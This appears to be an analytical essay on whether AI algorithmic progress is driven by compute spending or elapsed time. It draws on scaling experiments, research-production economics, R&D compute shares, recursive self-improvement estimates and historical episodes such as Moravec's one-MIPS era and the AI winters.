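Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year. The exponents show why. A tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage over an LSTM about 2.4-fold, so compute growth of about 3.5-fold a year raises it about 1.63-fold. Measured against a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, the same models have a constant advantage of 2-fold, the assumed benefit of mixture of experts. Here is the series with an invented starting advantage of 1,000-fold over the LSTM:

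| Year | Training compute (first year = 1) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 43 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 4,330 times as much compute to match the last model, but nobody was going to use that much to train one.

The choice of reference also changes the split between compute and time. With an LSTM as the reference, effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year (3.5 × 1.63), and training compute accounts for 72% of that growth on a log scale. With a dense transformer as the reference, training compute accounts for 100%. Both calculations use the same models and losses. A forecaster using an old baseline could therefore keep measuring rapid algorithmic progress while developers gained nothing over the methods they already had.

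### How much weight the experiments can bear

The models were tiny, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than that of the largest runs, so most of the 3,360-fold figure is extrapolation.

Small errors in the exponents therefore greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP constant, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

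Poor tuning could also bias the shares. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers, and few have made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a second layer did not help the LSTM, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search at every scale might make the LSTM's scaling curve steeper. That would narrow the gap between the two designs and weaken the evidence for scale dependence.

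The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and measures only pre-training loss. For mixture of experts, it relies on the literature and assumes a 2-fold benefit, but Forethought cites two papers with larger estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. Both papers found that the benefit grows with compute. If they are right, the study misclassifies an important improvement as scale-independent and underestimates how much progress depends on scale.

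Anson Ho, first author on the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, replied in a newsletter for Epoch AI. He accepts that scale dependence probably explains part of the measured progress and that earlier estimates, including his own, were misleading as a result. He objects to extrapolating so far from one set of small experiments, because the relationship between gains and scale could change at larger scales. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent methods.

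*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further than Ho. The essay attributes less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to core algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The estimate combines up to 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes and a guess of 2-fold for everything the paper left out. One commenter listed many omitted innovations from recent Chinese models, and credited one optimiser, Muon, with about 2-fold. A coauthor of the paper replied that these came after the period it covers. That explains the paper's omissions, but it means the essay's lower estimate for the years since 2023 rests largely on a guess.

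### Better data

Scale dependence can't explain all of the date term, particularly in studies of benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and better training data does little to improve a model's predictions of unrelated web pages. It can improve exam scores much more if it contains clear explanations and worked problems. The date term in a benchmark study therefore probably includes more of the progress from better data than the date term in a study of loss.

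In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment designed to separate the effect of training data from that of the model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public dataset. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

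The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from a much larger scrape of the web and uses a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model. The researchers used the same tokenizer and context length throughout and repeated the runs behind their scaling curves, though they could not tune every setting for every recipe.

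The researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The separate effects overlapped, as they did in the ablations. The 12.0-fold figure also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose.

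Results from larger models suggest that data still matter well beyond 10^19 FLOP. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, or nearly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Three modern datasets gave average scores of 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on ten tasks. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change studied in the paper. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), developers trained four configurations on 2 trillion tokens each, introducing new data, architecture and settings in turn. The new data alone improved all 13 reported scores.

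Neither comparison shows whether the compute-equivalent gain from data grows or shrinks with scale. Filtering could become less valuable for large models because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and because they need so much text that strict filters would force them to repeat the same pages. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering does harm once compute is large enough. If that holds at the frontier, the 12.0-fold figure overstates how much the same datasets would help a leading developer.

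The 3.7-fold figure may understate the value of model research for a different reason. Many innovations keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory, which doesn't help small models that already train without trouble. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains that scaling works only with very careful engineering. Such work makes more compute usable, and a regression will credit the resulting gain to compute.

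### Is better data bought, or does it accumulate?

The case for data predates the September experiment. In his reply for Epoch AI, Ho credits the best version of it to an AI researcher who pointed to the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text (text written by AI models), aimed at the tasks developers care about. One of the researcher's examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture. Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

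*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, as a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that the reduction could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The total reduction is real, but this breakdown is a guess, even though its factors multiply to the right total.

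The public datasets in the experiment improved mainly because researchers chose better web pages, not because people had written more of them. Most of the datasets are selections from the same large archive, Common Crawl. Anyone can download them, so a company that trained on UltraFineWeb in 2025 got the benefit of six years of progress in web data without paying for it. That fits the view that AI progress follows elapsed time, but there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

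Frontier developers now buy much of their data. According to Epoch AI, Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks through reinforcement learning. A regression on training compute leaves out this spending, so its effects end up in the date term.

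Synthetic data take compute as well as money to produce, but the usual count of training compute leaves out the model that generated them. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency when the larger model's compute isn't counted.

Collecting some data might take time that money can't shorten. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought doubts that this would stop rapid progress, partly because it expects AI systems to generate millions of examples themselves, at a real cost. Each new kind of AI would still start without such examples, and producing them would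 slow it down.

If spending on data stayed flat, the amount of progress from data would depend on the kind of data. Free datasets would keep improving for a while, though more slowly as researchers exhaust the easy gains from selection. A developer with a constant data budget could also buy new expert examples every year. But if the same improvement requires larger purchases each year, as it does with compute, steady progress from data also requires growing spending. Nobody has published a scaling law for purchased data that would show whether this is so.

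## Can research progress be bought, or does it need time?

The question about purchased data applies to research as a whole: does steady progress need ever larger inputs? Economists study it with an equation from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the multiplier on training compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the research input, such as compute for experiments or the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up research at any one time. Doubling the input doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency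 rises.

### What the equation implies

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, so in a steady state

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If λ/β is 1 and research input triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. If the input stops growing, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom keeps rising, so progress slows.

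If β were zero, a constant research effort would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, as the calendar view predicts. If λ were zero, extra research effort would have no effect. The spending view can hold for algorithms only if both exponents are clearly above zero.

A steady record reveals only their ratio. The table compares two invented fields, both with a ratio of 1 and with inputs that triple every year until they stop growing:

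| | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.2, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency before the freeze | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| First year after the freeze | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Second year | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Third year | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Fifth year | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

The two fields have identical histories, but the growth rate halves within a year in the first and takes four and a half years to halve in the second. Suddenly doubling spending would double the speed of research in the first field but raise it by only 15% in the second.

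Whitfill and colleagues argue that progress settles at its new steady rate within months because compute is growing so fast. How long this takes depends on λ. If inputs triple every year, half of the adjustment takes about eight months when λ is 1 and about three years when λ is 0.2.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

The best evidence that β is above zero comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared rates of improvement with research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Effort rose substantially while progress per researcher fell.

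Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" For decades, the industry kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years by steadily expanding its research. The regular pace makes it look as if progress simply followed the date, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold rise in research effort over four decades is about 7% a year, and the doubling every two years in Moore's law is about 41% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is about five times the first, so λ/β is about 5 for chips. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2, and freezing research effort would have halved the pace of Moore's law after about 14 years.

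For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates a ratio of about 1. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The figure for inputs is based on staff numbers at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. With λ again at 1, freezing research inputs would halve the pace of algorithmic progress in about 11 months. AI research therefore seems to depend much more on growing inputs than chip research did.

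However, the AI estimate is much less reliable. It relies on a few years of data, during which developers could borrow ideas from universities and from each other. If AI progress depends on the research effort of the whole field, and that effort grew more slowly than the leading companies did, the ratio is higher than 1 and progress would slow more gradually.

### Experiments use most of the compute

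Compute for experiments is the easiest research input to count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare total R&D compute with the cost of the runs that produced released models:

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
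| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. For OpenAI, Epoch AI also excluded "derisking runs", trial runs that prepare for a final one. The shares are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The figures also measure dollars instead of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

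Companies spend billions of dollars on experiments, which suggests they think compute matters to research. Economists can use companies' budgets to estimate how much it matters. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when that input grows by 1%. If companies misjudge what works, the shares still reflect what they believe.

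Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. We would expect this if gains depend on scale, as they seem to for the transformer. Forethought, which expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically, also accepts that past progress in software needed exponential growth in compute.

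### A case for people

Douglas and Verstyuk reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what matters most. Their model of AI research is

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where Y is research output, K is computing capacity, L is the number of researchers and A is now their productivity. Doubling compute alone would raise output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers would raise it by 74%.

They took the 0.2 from official statistics for the American research and development industry, rather than fitting it to the history of AI. In that industry, payroll accounts for about 80% of value added (the value of output minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). They attributed the other 20% to capital, which in their model means computers. They measured K from national investment in computers and the price of computing power, and L from the number of computer scientists and systems analysts.

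The model fits five decades of AI papers and patents quite well, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.93. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years and computing capacity about every two, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.2. The fit is weaker for image recognition (0.66), language modelling (0.71) and a combined index of thousands of benchmark results (0.73).

The figure of 0.2 is doubtful as compute's share at today's AI companies, partly because Douglas and Verstyuk's model assumes that AI has always used the same fraction of all computing capacity, which they themselves question. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022, which suggests that AI's share grew quickly. The benchmark index also doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than the model predicts, and they find that faster growth in AI compute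 would better explain this pace.

The payroll data have a similar problem, because most research companies don't buy thousands of AI chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If compute made up the other two thirds, the same method would give it an exponent of about 0.67, and doubling compute would raise research output by 59%.

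The long record is also a weaker test than it appears. Compute, staff and output all grew fairly smoothly, so many combinations of exponents would fit, and Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that researchers' productivity may have been rising on its own. Their measure of computing capacity grew over those decades almost entirely because computing power got cheaper, so its history is mostly evidence about falling prices and offers little evidence about what larger budgets can do.

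### Whether compute and researchers can replace each other

A shortage of compute would matter less if a lab with many researchers and few chips could compensate with cleverer experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a company can largely replace compute with researchers or the reverse, but when σ is near 0, extra researchers are useless without more compute.

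Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for employees should buy much more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

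They then changed one assumption. Larger models need larger experiments, so the useful input may be the number of experiments near frontier size that a company can run, rather than raw compute. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

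The data can't show which of the two is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and most of the variation comes from the steady growth of training compute over time. Companies also don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so there is almost no variation from which to estimate its effect. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumed proportion also looks very different from the accounts for 2024, when OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of research.

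Even if research labour and compute are complements, research might speed up a great deal before a lack of compute limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with unlimited research labour, no extra compute and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. With equal weights on both inputs, the standard formula then limits the speed-up to about 30-fold (0.5^(−5) = 32). A smaller σ would lower this limit sharply, to only twofold at 0.5.

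A randomised experiment could measure σ much better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to their research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What money can't hurry

Some experiments and long training runs have to happen one after another, whatever the budget. It is also hard to increase the number of trained researchers quickly, because each one takes years to train. A company can hire researchers from its rivals, but that doesn't add any to the field. Large teams have to coordinate, and new staff need help from the colleagues who best know the code and the experiments that failed.

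In the equation, such delays reduce λ. Whitfill and Wu allow for such a penalty but don't estimate its size. If λ is 0.5, a company that suddenly multiplied its research input by ten would work only about 3.2 times as fast. Growing over several years would work better because people would have time to train and experiments would have time to build on each other.

If the historical ratio of λ to β is about 1, a low λ implies a low β, so progress would slow only gradually after a budget freeze. Evidence that extra spending does little to speed up research is therefore some evidence that progress would continue for a while if budgets stopped growing.

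### The NanoGPT speedrun

Open optimisation contests show what research can do on fixed hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. According to a 2025 account quoted in *Recursive self-improvement*, an investment newsletter, training took about 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025, participants had cut the time to 3 minutes, and it stayed close to that until July.

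The contest's 15-fold gain in about a year, without faster chips, shows that finding good ideas doesn't always take a frontier budget. One of those ideas, the Muon optimiser, has since been used to train large Chinese models, so at least some discoveries from three-minute runs also work at large scale. The contest can't show whether ideas that help only at large scale could be found this way, because their benefit wouldn't be visible in such small runs.

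If ideas get harder to find, the equation predicts a stall like the one in 2025. But participants may also have lost interest, or there may have been little left to improve in a three-minute run, and the account doesn't include how much work people put in. Interviews with contributors suggest that each 1% improvement in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the time would then take about 69 improvements and cost $170,000, provided that later improvements cost no more than earlier ones.

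*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AI agents that also tried the task found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at budgets where the agents had nearly stopped. This result comes from a single run by the agents. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes another experiment, in which an automated system tried about 700 changes to speed up the training of a GPT-2-level model and kept 20. Together, the 20 changes cut training time by 11%, or about 0.6% each, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

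### When AI does the research

If AI can do research, a company can turn compute into research labour almost at once, without having to find and train people. Whitfill and Wu describe the supply of labour this way:

L = H + (A × K)/c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute each AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. As A rises, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can raise A further. This feedback is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement.

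Leading developers already use AI heavily in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding there moved from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from less than 5% to 80%, and that code output per person rose about eightfold. These are the company's own figures, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions are more relevant. In these, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

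*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether this feedback could sustain itself while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stayed constant. It multiplies three elasticities:

(λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. The paper takes λ/β as 1 and the last term as 6.5, with capability measured in ECI points. For progress to accelerate, each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

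The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points. The real figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. But an average over the period could hide a recent increase.

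The comparison depends heavily on λ/β. The table keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and uses other estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | about 42% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 10-fold (the highest estimate) | 2.1 | about 7% |

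With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But that estimate is more recent, and if research inputs have also grown faster in recent years, λ/β would be lower than the table suggests. Forethought points to an uncertainty in the other direction. If holding training compute constant halved the rate of algorithmic progress, because many improvements depend on scale, the 15% threshold would double to about 31%.

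Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that step came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double. The agents quickly exhausted the easy improvements on NanoGPT, which suggests that something like this can happen. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for such bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation.

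Self-sustaining feedback would undermine both simple views, because each year's progress would be larger than the last, even on a flat budget.

Weaker feedback would reduce the slowdown but not prevent it. If λ and β are both 1 and each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, efficiency would grow about 2.5-fold in the first year after outside inputs stopped growing and 1.4-fold in the fifth. Without feedback, it would grow 2.1-fold and 1.2-fold in those years.

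Forecasters can't tell which case applies from the pace of progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback and the rising difficulty of research work against each other over successive development cycles. It finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback. Forecasters would have to measure the feedback directly, along with how much of each improvement carries over to the next model and how long a development cycle takes.

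## What happened when spending and progress moved apart?

Nobody will hold the AI industry's budgets flat for five years to test the effect on progress. The closest substitutes are periods when spending, computing power and progress stopped rising together. Most of these are poor experiments because people set the budgets in response to the progress they saw. But a few of them help separate the effects of causes that have risen together in recent years.

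### Thirty years at one MIPS

The longest example comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He claims that from 1960 to 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

The power stayed flat because AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines. The prices below come mostly from Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*:

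| Period | Price of a typical AI machine | Example | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | up to $10 million | PDP-6 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | PDP-10 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | VAX | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Sun-3 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | $1,000 | low-end personal computer | 1 MIPS |

American defence money paid for large machines after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but this funding shrank as the Vietnam war ended. It recovered a little in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were sharing it. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine cost so little that nobody needed to buy anything slower, and falling prices finally gave researchers more computing power. A typical program ran on 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

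Moravec reports that AI "marked time" for thirty years, and that programs then began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. We would expect this pattern if progress followed the compute behind each program, with a stall until 1990 and faster progress afterwards. If progress followed elapsed time, AI should have improved steadily across all four decades.

He supports this with examples of how much computing power particular tasks needed. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and the same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

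Chess is the most useful comparison because chess programs improved during the decades when, by Moravec's account, the rest of AI stood still. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, the rating of the best program rose from about 800 to over 2700, while the number of move sequences it could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 rating points for each tenfold increase, but not all of the gain came from search. Moravec also mentions a handful of good ideas and stores of known openings and endings.

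Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes a group at IBM that trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. The IBM group, which had the most compute, was using statistical methods years before they became standard in language processing around 1992, when ordinary computers were becoming powerful enough to run them.

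### Objections to Moravec

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anybody. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had a much faster machine before 1990.

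Moravec replied that supercomputers were out of reach for nearly everyone in AI. The few that researchers could get access to were hard to use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

He also worked out what a different division of the budget would do. Suppose that a human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, that a standard computer has 100 MIPS today, and that the price of computing halves every year. If each researcher has a machine m times as expensive as the standard one, the power arrives after

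years = log₂(10^6 / m)

With standard machines this takes 20 years. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the machines of the others saves one year. Keeping only ten of the thousand researchers and giving each a $10 million machine saves about six years, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

In Moravec's model, the time saved by a bigger budget depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. When prices halve every year, doubling the budget saves one year, and even multiplying it by 100 saves less than seven. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, as it has for AI chips, doubling the budget would save about 1.7 years. Moravec believed that compute set the pace of AI, yet his model comes close to a calendar forecast, because compute gets cheaper at a predictable rate and extra spending saves relatively little time.

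Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected those fields to need a lot of computing power. They chose problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, such as the facts a program needs to understand a story. Moravec's evidence therefore comes from the fields most likely to support him. Moravec answered that intelligence needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge, and conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if compute suddenly became abundant.

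Moravec's claim that progress stalled is also a participant's judgement. Chess has ratings, but nobody kept a comparable score for the rest of AI from 1960 to 1990. The computing power available to each program stayed flat, but the number of machines grew, so the field's total compute rose. If Moravec is right about the stall, many small experiments were a poor replacement for large ones.

### The AI winters

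The usual history of AI includes two "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest in the field, one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. Such periods could help show whether progress follows time or spending, because spending should fall while time passes, but the 1970s winter is a bad example.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the cuts of the 1970s hurt a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of a damning British report on the field, and 3,500 by mid-1978. This is compatible with Moravec's account of a growing number of researchers with ageing machines. If progress did stall, having nearly three times as many people did not make up for the lack of compute. Membership is a loose measure of research effort, though, because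 many members may have joined only for the newsletter.

Disappointment also caused some of the cuts. American funding for machine translation largely ended after an official committee questioned in 1966 whether it was feasible, so slow progress preceded the drop in spending. A 1973 law provides a better test because the reason for it had little to do with how well AI was going. Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose because politicians worried about military influence over universities. But the law affected mainly a few laboratories, and the same lack of a measure of progress makes it impossible to say how much their work suffered.

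The opposite happened in the 1980s, when large sums of money went into AI. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a rush into expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules written down from interviews with human experts. Governments increased funding because they feared Japanese competition. Cyc, a project with 400 researchers and more than $500 million, set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand. The Pentagon's research agency started a large programme, assuming that existing methods would be ready for wide use once hardware improved.

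The results were poor for the money. Work on speech went well, but the agency gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. The computer maker DEC said its expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, which few other companies could afford. The decade is evidence against the view that money reliably buys progress. The best explanation for the poor results is that most of the money went into writing rules, which takes more experts as the system grows and gains little from a faster computer.

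In the AI winter that followed, spending fell while compute grew. Grants became harder to get, investors abandoned AI start-ups, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Over the same years, cheaper chips gave each program several hundred times more computing power. Progress continued, and from 1996 banks installed machines that used a neural network to read handwritten cheques. By the end of the decade, a home computer could take dictation.

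Of the early episodes, this one best supports the calendar view, since AI improved through a long slump in funding. The improvement depended on compute, but the whole computer industry was paying to make compute cheaper, so AI researchers didn't have to. The slump may look deeper than it was, because some of the work was funded under other names. IBM never called its speech research AI, and people who worked on neural networks often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the AI winters are not outliers in their long record of AI research.

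### The growth of compute after 2010

From about 2010, developers began spending more on compute instead of waiting for chips to get cheaper. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, compared with the twofold annual growth that Moravec reports for the 1990s. AI progress should then have sped up if it follows spending, but not if it strictly follows elapsed time.

AI progress appears to have accelerated. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the standard method for training neural networks with several layers, but these networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, when they came to dominate the field. A lack of compute and data held the method back for twenty-five years, which is hard to reconcile with progress at a steady yearly rate.

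However, no measure of general capability covers the break. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and the data behind Epoch AI's study of recent trends start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Training data had grown along with compute, because the web had by then supplied far more images and text. Success also attracted money, so some of the spending resulted from progress instead of causing it.

### The acceleration since 2024

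The most recent break is much better documented. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the full series since 2019.

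METR later corrected its modelling, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the faster pace, so it doesn't remove the acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, which is still much shorter than 196 days.

A straight line and a gentle curve can both look right on a chart, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested which kinds of curve would have forecast best. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The test worked as follows:

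1. Take only the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Fit eight curves to those data. One is a single straight line, one has separate lines for reasoning models and other models, one is a line that may bend once, and five accelerate smoothly.
3. Compare each curve's predictions with the scores of models released later, mainly over the next six months.
4. Add one more observation to the data and repeat.

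The researchers then removed data points to see whether the ranking changed, and prepared the data in four ways. One method fills in the days between releases so that a burst of new models doesn't look like faster progress.

Alternatives outperformed the single straight line on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the study provides stronger evidence that progress accelerated than it does for the shape of that acceleration.

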